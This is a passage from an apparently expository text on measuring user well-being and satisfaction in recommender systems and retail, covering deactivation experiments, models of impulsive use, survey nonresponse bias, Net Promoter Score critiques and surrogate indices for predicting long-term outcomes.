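A much larger study followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, analysed 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers randomly assigned 27 per cent to a treatment group and offered them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that the groups would differ only in how long they stayed off and how much they were paid. Afterwards,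 participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

The six-week Facebook group scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the one-week group on an index of the three answers. This difference was statistically clear but small, since the average psychological intervention in a 2021 review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram effect was 0.041 standard deviations, and it no longer met the researchers' preset threshold after they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

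The participants were therefore regular users whose mood, on average, improved slightly when they stayed away. A company that aimed only at retention would have counted their continued use as a success. There are several reasons not to draw a stronger conclusion. Everyone in the study had been willing to leave for $25 a week, and people who value the platforms more may respond differently. Most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other phone apps, so the comparison is largely between one app and another. The experiments also removed the whole service, so they cannot show how people would feel if they kept it but its ranking were designed for a different aim.

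The results also illustrate why well-being is hard to use as an aim. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 4,400 survey answers in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A change to ranking usually has a much smaller effect than removing the service. If its effect were 0.01, the company would need about 157,000 answers in each group. Mood is also only part of what people care about. Someone might accept feeling slightly worse to keep up with the news.

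### How more use can bring less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company can harm its users while sincerely trying to please them. In its example, a party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest would have preferred the host to take it away.

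Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a considered self, and treat the considered self's preferences as what the person actually wants. The user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self, and the time it takes would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self may carry on anyway, with probability p after each item. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness".

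A session therefore has two phases. The considered self wants an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the phases together gives:

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and that the company makes its content steadily more moreish:

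| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions lengthen as the user benefits less, until the user abruptly quits, so they are longest at the point where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when only moreishness changes.

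The company could also have reached an average of 7.5 items per session by offering content that holds the considered self's interest for longer, with p at 0 and q at about 0.867. The user's benefit would then be 3.75. The company could not use session length alone to distinguish this improvement from the change that left the user with no benefit.

Gripping content is often also better, so the company should not remove everything moreish. If v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p in the same example, the user's benefit peaks at 3.5 when p is 0.5. A company that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.86, where sessions last almost 11 items and the user gets no benefit.

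The model also shows that retention is weak evidence of how much a user benefits. She keeps visiting as long as the expected benefit is above zero, whether it is 2.5 or 0.2. When she has fewer good alternatives, W is lower, and she will keep returning for worse content. Retention is even weaker evidence in practice, because in the model the considered self always decides whether to visit, whereas a habitual user may open the app on impulse.

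Kleinberg and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how moreish any real platform is. But there is some evidence for the gap between use and preference. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

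### Whether users can steer the system themselves

If people could teach a system what they want by ignoring everything else, a company would have less need to write their considered preferences into the system's aim. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead users would have to plan to do this. In its model, a user's considered self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm tries to maximise engagement and updates its estimate of what kind of user it is serving after each response.

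One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The singer keeps her listening for longer, so the algorithm has a reason to recommend the singer. She can discourage it by refusing to start those songs, but each refusal costs her something she would have enjoyed. Other listeners make her task harder if many of them really do prefer the singer. When their influence is too strong for her to shift the opening recommendation, refusing is worthwhile only if:

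1/(1 − γ) > R / (R − r)

Here γ is her discount factor, R is her reward from calm music and r is her smaller reward from the singer. The left-hand side is her effective horizon, roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. If R is 10 and r is 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If r is 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead, because she gains so little from each correct recommendation. A less patient listener accepts the singer every time, which is the behaviour the algorithm was built to maximise.

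A small button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. The listener can then signal her preference without refusing so many songs. If k is the time she spends on calm music as a fraction of the time she spends on the singer, and c is the cost of pressing the button, the required horizon falls to:

(R − kr + c) / (R − r)

When k is 0.5 and c is 1, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5 recommendations in the easier case and from 20 to 12.5 in the harder one.

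Shirali assumes that users know how rewarding each item is to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. He also leaves out content creators, who may change what they make in response. Real users are often unsure what they want, which would probably make it harder for them to steer the algorithm. His result still gives reason to doubt that companies can rely on users to protect their own long-term interests, since those who most need protection from their impulses are likely to be the least able to plan ahead.

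### The paternalism objection

Critics may object that aiming at what people would want on reflection is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides people's choices for their own good. They argue that adults' choices are the best available evidence of what they want, so if a viewer keeps watching, the company has no better grounds for saying that she would rather stop.

A user's choices may conflict. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may also have set an alarm to remind her to go to bed at eleven. A company that maximises viewing time acts on the first choice and ignores the second. Her late-night viewing may still reflect what she wants, because considered preferences can also be mistaken. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that considered preferences represent what the whole person wants, but a defender of impulse can reject that assumption. For example, people sometimes say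 in surveys that they want documentaries because it sounds respectable, when they are content with game shows.

The objection also depends on the premise that any aim other than observed choice replaces the customer's judgement with the company's. That is true if managers decide for themselves that documentaries are good for people, but much less so if they ask customers. Moehring and colleagues define long-term user value by people's own "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", and regard the controls and settings that people choose as the most robust evidence of it. Where a platform lacks such evidence, they suggest using the accounts people follow, or surveying some users and predicting how others would answer. They treat widespread regret as a sign that the platform has misjudged what its users value in the long term.

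Asking users solves only part of the problem. Moehring and colleagues acknowledge that only a fraction of users adopt controls, and that the controls often appear to have little or no effect on what those users see. Most people therefore get the default that someone at the company chose.

Maximising engagement is also a choice about what to show people, and often a more profitable one. The further premise that a company has no right to make such choices, particularly when it profits from them, therefore counts equally against maximising engagement. A company has to choose some default, but it can at least make its choice open to challenge. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the data and weights in their ranking systems, and the metrics they use to measure long-term value and to judge their product teams. The team metrics matter because employees' pay and recognition may depend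 on them, whatever the company's stated aim. A company could publish one set of metrics and use another, so they also recommend independent audits.

Publishing an aim allows people to object to it, but does not mean they have consented. A shopper who dislikes the retailer's aim can buy her lamp elsewhere, but someone whose friends all use the same social network cannot leave so easily. The objection that users have not consented is strongest when a platform infers preferences that such users have never expressed. Moehring and colleagues would have a platform show minors non-personalised recommendations when it has too little information about what serves them in the long run.

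## Customer satisfaction: an outcome the logs do not record

Satisfaction is a person's own judgement of how well a product or answer served them. Two buyers can use the same lamp for the same number of hours and judge it differently, because one wanted a reading light and the other a decoration. Either buyer may change their mind if the switch comes loose after a month. A satisfaction score therefore has a definite meaning only if we specify who judged what, and when.

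Companies often rely on outcomes that their systems record anyway. Each of these can occur without satisfaction, and satisfaction can occur without any of them:

| Recorded outcome | A dissatisfied customer who has it | A satisfied customer who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A man who spends an hour on a help page that never answers his question | A woman who finds the answer in the first line and closes the page |
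| Repeat purchase | The owner of a bad printer, who has to buy the only cartridges that fit it | A couple who buy an excellent wardrobe and need only one |
| Recommendation to others | A student who refers his friends to get the £10 reward | A man whose foot cream works and who tells nobody |
| Absence of complaint | A camper who throws away a broken £6 torch because complaining is too much trouble | A buyer who loves her new coat but writes in about the torn parcel |

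*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google, 2021) analysed more than two million ratings that users of a commercial platform gave to items they had watched, read or listened to. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But people who had finished the same proportion still gave very different ratings, so this measure of engagement is weak evidence of whether a particular person was satisfied.

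### Why the judgement is missing

A shop's software records a sale because the payment passes through it. Satisfaction is the customer's judgement, so it enters the records only if somebody asks and the customer answers.

Companies seldom ask customers whether they are satisfied, because questions interrupt what people came to do. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of views, and that users click on fewer than 2 per cent of these questionnaires. The platform therefore gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views, while it can record watch time for all of them.

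Customers may also form their judgement after the company has asked for it. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once somebody has watched seven seconds or half of the clip. That may be long enough to judge a joke, but a viewer finds out whether a recipe is any good only after cooking it. If the retailer surveyed its customers on the day of delivery, nearly all the lamps would still work, so the survey would miss any dissatisfaction with lamps that failed later.

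Customers can't report on a product they were never shown. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) explains that how someone would rate a film if they saw it is a question about an intervention, as in a clinical trial where the film is the treatment. Ordinary ratings would answer it only if chance determined who watched which film. If the retailer shows heavy walking boots only to keen hikers, who rate them 4.7 out of 5, a model may wrongly predict that everybody would like them. Testing the model on ratings left out of its training will not reveal the mistake if those ratings also come from hikers. Carraro and Bridge (2020), in *Debiased offline evaluation of recommender systems*, warn that results on such data are unlikely to predict real-world performance reliably unless researchers correct for the bias.

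The retailer would get more answers by running more surveys, but it still would not know what customers will think of a lamp in ninety days or what people would think of boots they have never seen.

### Who answers a survey

A low response rate does little harm if the people who answer resemble those who don't. The trouble starts when satisfaction itself affects who answers. Imagine that the retailer surveys 1,000 buyers of a lamp, of whom 800 are satisfied. The satisfied buyers have little to say and only 5 per cent of them answer, against 20 per cent of the dissatisfied:

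| | Buyers | Response rate | Answers | Weight per answer | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 800 | 5% | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Dissatisfied | 200 | 20% | 40 | 5 | 200 |

Half of the 80 answers are favourable, so the survey shows 50 per cent satisfaction. The retailer can correct the figure by inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate. Each satisfied respondent then represents 1/0.05 = 20 buyers and each dissatisfied one 1/0.20 = 5, which gives the true figure of 80 per cent.

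The difficulty is that the retailer doesn't know the two response rates. It sees only that it sent 1,000 surveys and received 40 favourable and 40 unfavourable answers. If N is the number of satisfied buyers, and a and b are the response rates of the satisfied and the dissatisfied, then:

N × a = 40

(1,000 − N) × b = 40

These two equations have three unknowns. They hold if 800 buyers are satisfied and the rates are 5 and 20 per cent, if 500 are satisfied and both rates are 8 per cent, or if 200 are satisfied and the rates are 20 and 5 per cent. Without a further assumption, the retailer can conclude only that between 40 and 960 of the buyers are satisfied. Surveying a million buyers would not remove this ambiguity.

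In practice companies estimate response rates from observable characteristics such as age, location and past activity. Weighting answers by these estimates removes the bias only if people who look the same in the records are equally likely to answer, regardless of what they think of the product. Suppose that 120 of the dissatisfied buyers returned their lamps and that the retailer weights its answers by whether a buyer made a return. Among these 120 it has 24 answers, all unfavourable. Among the other 880 it has 56 answers, 40 of them favourable, so it estimates that 880 × 40/56, or about 629, are satisfied. Its estimate rises from 50 to 63 per cent, still well short of the true 80 per cent, because the unhappy buyers who kept their lamps are four times as likely to answer as the satisfied buyers in the same group.

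To do better, the retailer needs information about the 920 people who did not answer. It could phone a random sample of them. If everyone in the sample replied, it would find about 83 per cent satisfied, and including the original 80 answers would bring the overall figure back to about 80 per cent. But phone calls are expensive, and some people will not pick up.

The retailer also cannot assume that customers who don't respond are satisfied. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found the opposite at Google: response rates rose with satisfaction scores. If the lamp buyers had followed this pattern, with 20 per cent of satisfied buyers and 5 per cent of dissatisfied ones responding, the survey would have shown 94 per cent satisfaction. A person who doesn't respond gives no score, so the Google finding must rest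 on scores averaged or predicted for groups. It is good evidence of a bias but cannot show the bias's full size.

The researchers trained a single model on two tasks at once: predicting how satisfied a user was with an item, and predicting how likely that user was to answer a survey about it. They used the second prediction to weight the errors in the first:

total error = Σ (1/p) × error on the answer

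where p is the predicted probability of that answer arriving. Weights of this kind can become extreme. An answer with a p of 0.001 would count a thousand times, so one eccentric user could distort the model. The team therefore capped the weights, accepting some remaining bias in return for steadier estimates. In a live test, time spent on unsatisfying items fell overall. It fell most among users who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

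*USM* (2024) describes a similar correction in another industrial recommender. In live tests, surveyed users reported inappropriate content 3.53 per cent less often. Both systems estimate response rates from recorded characteristics, so the problem that remained in the lamp example could also affect both.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that A/B tests don't solve this problem either. Suppose that each version has 1,000 users, 800 of them satisfied. With the old version, 10 per cent of both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer the survey, so it correctly shows 80 per cent satisfaction. The new version annoys some people enough that they leave before the survey appears, which halves the response rate among dissatisfied users to 5 per cent. The survey then shows 89 per cent satisfaction, although the number of satisfied users is still 800.

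### Predicting the missing ratings at Google

An optimising system needs a value for every option it compares, including the vast majority that nobody has rated. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, is a later version of the 2021 paper and describes how Google supplied these values in a large recommender. Several programs nominate items from the whole catalogue, and a ranking model then chooses which to show. The researchers changed the reward of one nominating program, which learns by trial and error to favour items that earn high rewards.

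The researchers first collected ratings. The platform surveys users uniformly, asking them to rate an item from their recent history from one to five, and about 2 per cent respond. They counted ratings of four or five as satisfied because user studies supported that division.

They then trained an imputation model, which fills in missing ratings by predicting the probability that a user would find an item satisfying. Its inputs are the numerical descriptions of users and items that the recommender has already learned from its much larger engagement records. Most of the ratings were high, so the model could have learned to predict that every user would be satisfied with every item. To prevent this, the researchers gave low ratings three to five times the weight of high ones, then adjusted the model's predictions to match the real proportions of high and low ratings.

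Finally, they multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted satisfaction:

reward = engagement × p, if p is above 0.75

reward = 0, otherwise

Without the cut-off, a less satisfying video can earn a higher reward by holding the viewer for longer. If one video holds a viewer for ten minutes with a p of 0.7, and another holds her for six minutes with a p of 0.9, simple multiplication gives them rewards of 7 and 5.4. With the cut-off, the rewards are 0 and 5.4. In Google's live tests, simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The version with the cut-off did considerably better.

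The main test ran for more than a month on a fixed set of randomly assigned traffic. The control group's nominating program used engagement alone as its reward. Both outcomes in the first two rows below changed by a statistically significant amount:

| Outcome | Change with predicted satisfaction in the reward |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
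| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals of recommended items | −3.03% |

The changes are small, but the researchers altered only one source of candidates on a platform that already had a separate ranking stage. They also kept the engagement term, so the results don't show the effect of rewarding satisfaction alone.

The two headline measures are predictions. Survey answers were too scarce to evaluate the test, so Google used a second model, with a different design and different inputs, to estimate how satisfying each item was. But if that model learned from the same kind of survey, both the reward and the measure of success left out people who never answer surveys. The falls in dislikes and dismissals are more independent evidence, because the imputation model used neither as an input or a target. They show that users rejected fewer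 items, but not whether users were still happy with the recommendations months later.

### When the predicted rating is wrong

Once the reward includes a predicted rating, the recommender is trained as if that rating were true. Suppose a type of video satisfies 60 per cent of viewers, but the model predicts 85 per cent because mostly fans answer the surveys. Ten minutes of viewing then earns a reward of 8.5, instead of the zero it would earn with a correct prediction, and training makes the recommender nominate such videos more often.

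An optimiser also tends to select items that the model overrates. If the model overrates some videos and underrates others by equal amounts, the overrated ones are more likely to reach the top of the list. New surveys can correct an ordinary overestimate once more people have seen the video. But if the model overrates a video because disappointed viewers don't answer surveys, new surveys won't correct the error if those viewers still don't answer.

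A model can predict ratings well and still be of little use for choosing between items. Google's model predicted ratings as accurately from information about the user and context alone as from information about the item alone. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from identifying users who give generous ratings, which doesn't help decide what to show each of them. The model was more accurate when it used both kinds of information.

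To guard against early errors, Google trained the recommender on engagement alone until the imputation model had learned enough, and then added predicted satisfaction. Li and colleagues worry instead that a separately trained satisfaction model cannot keep up with new answers. At Kuaishou, they train the ranking model directly on questionnaire answers as these arrive, and give the answers their own parameters so that the much larger volume of viewing data doesn't outweigh them. Their criticism applies less to Google's system, which trains the recommender and the imputation model together and takes in new data within a day.

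Companies can also limit the effect of a doubtful prediction. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches a user's interests. Only 48.3 per cent of the videos that an earlier set of rules classed as good matches really were, according to users' survey answers. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent, so more than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong. Meta gives videos with high predictions only a modest boost in the ranking, so a mistaken prediction does less damage than it would if Meta multiplied the whole reward by the prediction.

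### Returns and complaints

Returns are more informative than clicks about satisfaction with the retailer's lamps, since a customer who sends one back has usually decided not to keep it. Return records also cover every buyer, including those who would not answer a survey. But the number of returns also depends on how easy it is to return something. If the retailer starts charging £5 for return postage, returns will fall without any rise in satisfaction. A generous policy can increase returns from people who order three sizes of a coat and happily keep one.

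Complaints are better for identifying problems than for measuring how common they are. Five letters about the same loose switch show the retailer what to fix, but not how many other buyers have put up with it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), which draws on two large surveys, examines people who tolerate unwanted recommendations instead of rejecting them. One of its hypotheses is that repeated tolerance erodes trust in the system. If so, a platform that counts only complaints and "not interested" clicks will miss the harm as it builds up.

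A complaint count can also easily fall without customers being any more satisfied. The retailer could halve its complaints by hiding its phone number, so it should include the count in an objective only if the ways customers can complain stay the same.

### The Net Promoter Score

Many companies ask customers whether they would recommend the company. The consultant Fred Reichheld introduced the best-known measure of this kind in 2003, in an article called *The One Number You Need to Grow*. Customers say how likely they would be to recommend the company to a friend, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and the rest are detractors. The Net Promoter Score is then:

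score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

Very different companies can have the same Net Promoter Score. One with 50 per cent promoters and 30 per cent detractors scores 20, and so does one with 20 per cent promoters and no detractors. If a company's angriest customers raise their ratings from 1 to 6, its score doesn't change.

Reichheld designed the score to identify loyal customers, not merely satisfied ones. In the Chief Marketer interview *Reichheld's New Metric*, he describes passives as perfectly satisfied for the moment but ready to switch if something better comes along. They count as neither promoters nor detractors in the score.

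His larger claim was that the score predicts growth. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* reports research by the consultancy Bain in which a score 12 points higher was associated with double the growth rate on average, though this varied substantially between industries. The article discloses that Bain and its author would share ownership of the score's trademark. Even if the correlation is sound, it doesn't show that raising the score makes a company grow, because a fast-growing company may have the money to improve its service, which would raise its score.

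Academic critics have disputed the claim that the score is better than other measures. In *Net Promoter Score (NPS) Does Not Predict Growth*, the marketing professor Byron Sharp quotes a journal article that found no support for calling it the "single most reliable indicator" of a company's ability to grow. According to the research consultancy MeasuringU, a 2015 study of 80,000 customers found that the score did not explain how people divide their spending among companies. Timothy Keiningham, who co-wrote that study and two critical papers from 2007, said that changes in a person's score are almost unrelated to changes in how they divide their spending.

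The critical studies also have weaknesses. MeasuringU notes that only one of the three that looked at future outcomes used the standard eleven-point question. That study, by de Haan and colleagues, found a small correlation between scores and customers' later intentions, although other measures predicted these better. *Taking the measure of net promoter score* finds that scores correspond to reported word of mouth in most but not all product categories.

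There is therefore strong evidence against treating the score as the one number a company needs, but weaker evidence against using it at all. The score has a more basic fault for the retailer's program, because customers answer a question about the company as a whole. The program cannot work out from a falling score which lamp to stop selling.

### Satisfaction and what people do later

Other measures besides the Net Promoter Score also have a weak link to behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Linking Customer Loyalty to Growth* describes the links among satisfaction, customer behaviour and financial results in general as modest. This may be because many satisfied customers have no reason to buy again, such as those who need only one wardrobe, and many dissatisfied customers have no alternative, such as those who can buy only one brand of cartridge.

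The wording of a question also affects what its answers predict. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They tested whether the answers improved a model that predicted from past behaviour whether a user would come back the next day:

| Question added to the model | Correct predictions |
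|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. A company that wants an early sign of retention should probably ask it, but that does not make it a better measure of satisfaction, since people also return out of habit. The test covered only the next day, so the other two questions might still help predict who leaves over a year.

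Improving satisfaction may still increase retention despite this result. Meta ranked Reels using predicted answers to the question about interests, in a test with more than 10 million users, and reports that retention improved, though it gives no figure. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent. The two findings are compatible because one rating may add little to a model that already has data on a person's habits, while showing that person better videos every day still gives them more reason to return. When Bakhshi and colleagues used predicted intentions to return in their own ranking, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 per cent over 14 days, with a margin of error nearly as large.

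In all these surveys, people answer questions about a video soon after it appears. For household goods, the retailer could survey the same buyers two weeks after delivery and again after ninety days. Suppose that 500 people answer both times, and 440 are satisfied at first but only 360 later. Satisfaction has fallen from 88 to 72 per cent, so a range that appeared to meet the managers' 85 per cent target has missed it. Because the same people answered twice, a change in the sample cannot explain the fall. The later figure may still be too high if the most disappointed buyers ignored the second survey. The retailer also gets it at least ten weeks after the first, and may have ordered another shipment of the same lamps by then.

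## Predicting delayed outcomes from early ones

The retailer has to decide whether to reorder a lamp before its ninety-day survey comes back. It could predict the later results from what it knows about each buyer after two weeks, such as whether she has returned anything or visited the shop again. An early outcome used this way is called a surrogate. The term comes from medicine, where researchers may judge a cancer treatment by tumour size because deaths take years to count. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) cites evidence that cancer researchers prefer to study treatments they can evaluate with short-run outcomes.

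### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction. Their method uses two sets of data, each with a gap:

| | Experiment | Past records |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person received the change | Yes | No |
| Surrogates | Yes | Yes |
| Background facts | Yes | Yes |
| Delayed outcome | Not yet | Yes |

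An analyst first uses the past records to estimate the surrogate index, which is the expected delayed outcome for a person with given surrogates and background facts:

μ(s, x) = E[Y given S = s and X = x, in the past records]

Y is the delayed outcome, S stands for the person's surrogates, and X for facts from before the experiment, such as her age or previous orders. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment. If chance decided who received the change, the estimated effect is the difference in the mean index:

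effect = mean of μ(S, X) with the change − mean of μ(S, X) without it

Suppose the retailer tests a more flattering style of product photograph (the figures are invented). In its past records, each return goes with £20 less margin from that customer over the year, and each repeat visit with £15 more. The new photographs raise returns by 0.04 per customer and repeat visits by 0.02. In a linear model like this one, the analyst multiplies each effect by its weight and adds the results:

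−20 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.02 = −0.80 + 0.30 = −0.50

The photographs would lose the retailer 50p per customer. If the analyst had counted only the visits, at the same weight, she would have estimated a gain of 30p. Refitting the model on visits alone would change the weight, but the estimate would still be a gain unless each extra visit in the past records was associated with more than 0.75 extra returns.

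The index can also be more precise than the outcome it predicts. A customer's yearly margin varies for many reasons unrelated to photographs, such as moving house, and the index leaves out the variation her surrogates cannot predict.

### The assumptions and how they fail

The estimate equals the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold. In the table, W is whether a person received the change, P is which of the two datasets she belongs to, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Y(1) and Y(0) are her delayed outcomes with and without the change, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding surrogates.

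| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the experiment | Among people with the same background, who received the change is unrelated to how they would have behaved with or without it |
| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the experiment | For people with the same surrogates and background, having received the change makes no difference to the prediction of the delayed outcome |
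| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | People with the same surrogates and background have the same pattern of delayed outcomes in both datasets |

Each also requires some overlap. Comparability, for instance, requires past records of people like those in the experiment. The retailer can't learn what five returns in a fortnight imply if nobody in those records made that many.

Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness. If the retailer instead showed the new photographs to its most loyal customers, their index would be higher than everyone else's even if the photographs had no effect.

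Surrogacy fails if the change affects the outcome by a route that the surrogates miss. Suppose the photographs also prompt customers to tell friends about the shop, and the friends' orders add 70p of margin per original customer. The true effect is then −0.50 + 0.70 = +0.20, so the index gives the wrong sign even though it includes both returns and visits. Surrogacy can also fail when no route is missing, if the surrogate and the outcome share a hidden cause. For example, people with more free time may visit more often and spend more anyway. A reminder that brings customers back doesn't give them more free time, so the weight of £15 would overstate what those visits are worth.

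Comparability fails if the relationship in the past records doesn't hold where the company runs its test. If the retailer tests the photographs in a country where a return is associated with only £5 less margin, the true effect is −5 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.02 = +0.10, while the index built from domestic records still gives −0.50. Athey and colleagues show that this bias is small if the change hardly moves the surrogates, because any error in the weights is then multiplied by a small number.

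A manager can't detect any of these failures from the two datasets, because neither contains both the change and the delayed outcome. If surrogacy and comparability fail, the method still correctly measures the change's effect on the index, but the index may not track margin.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" when a surrogate gives the wrong sign for the long-run effect. It seems paradoxical because a change can raise a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. In the retailer's case, the photographs increased repeat visits, and customers who visit more are worth more, yet the photographs lost money.

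Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertisement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the item, so clicks predicted purchases. A click-bait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone more interested, so a prediction based on past clicks would be too high. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second surrogate would probably reduce this error, since people who clicked out of curiosity soon leave. Several surrogates are generally safer than one for this reason, but they still miss any effect on purchases that none of them captures, such as one through word of mouth.

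### Checking predictions against results that arrived later

Researchers can test the method by setting aside late results they already have. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and records followed them for nine years. Over that period the programme raised average quarterly employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers put the long-term Riverside results aside and used 13,725 people at three other Californian sites as their past records. They then predicted the nine-year effect from early employment, earnings and welfare payments:

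| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Effect predicted by the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so the simple average over six quarters was nearly double the nine-year figure. The index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year figure, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller than the direct estimate's. It also worked for earnings, predicting a quarterly gain of $239 from six quarters of data, when the actual gain was $249.

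Choosing six quarters required hindsight, because an analyst who had stopped after three would have predicted 4.2 points without knowing that this was too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that researchers running the next job-training study can start with surrogates that have already been tested.

The researchers had the full results, so they could also check the assumptions. Among Riverside participants with the same first-quarter outcomes, employment was still 5.2 points higher for those in the programme, so one quarter of surrogates missed much of its effect. With six quarters, the remaining difference was 0.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparability assumption did worse, because among people with the same six-quarter history, employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere,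 a statistically significant difference that grew to 1.5 points with twelve quarters. The prediction may still have been accurate because a uniform gap between places cancels out in a comparison of treated and untreated people within Riverside.

The small standard error also depends on the assumptions. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption and used only the fact that employment is a yes-or-no outcome, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Dropping comparability instead gave a range from −7.6 to +19.4 points.

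Netflix has tested the approach on many more experiments over a much shorter period. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 new versions from 200 A/B tests of its personalisation algorithms. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict each version's effect on its 63-day average. Practitioners call an early value of the outcome itself an autosurrogate. The researchers weighted each day's value using either the same users' behaviour before the test or a similar earlier test.

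The paper reports that the 14-day predictions and the 63-day measurements led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. However, about 79 per cent of versions had no statistically significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that never found an effect would have agreed with the measurements about 79 per cent of the time. The paper also states that about 86.5 per cent of the predictions were not significant. If the 79 and 86.5 per cent figures are right, the predictions and measurements must have disagreed on at least 7.5 per cent of versions, so they cannot have agreed on more than 92.5 per cent.

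The index's precision and recall describe the launch decisions more directly. Of the versions that the 14-day index would have launched, 79 per cent also qualified for launch at 63 days (precision). Of the versions that qualified at 63 days, the index would have launched 65 per cent (recall). The paper's abstract omits the word "precision", so both numbers look like recall there. For every 100 versions that qualified at 63 days, the index would have launched 65 and missed 35. It would also have launched about 17 that did not qualify, none of which would have been significantly harmful at 63 days.

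Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are worthwhile despite the missed versions. Netflix would need about 53 per cent more tests to make up for those versions, and a two-week cycle could allow up to 300 per cent more tests than a two-month one. Their argument depends on extra tests costing little and on the company's additional ideas being as good as its existing ones.

The prediction problem in both studies was easier than the retailer's because the early data were part of the outcome being predicted. Six quarters are a sixth of the nine years being averaged, and 14 days are more than a fifth of 63. The retailer's ninety-day judgement has no early portion to use in this way. The Netflix result is also weak evidence about effects that take a year to develop, because two months is a short horizon for a subscription service.

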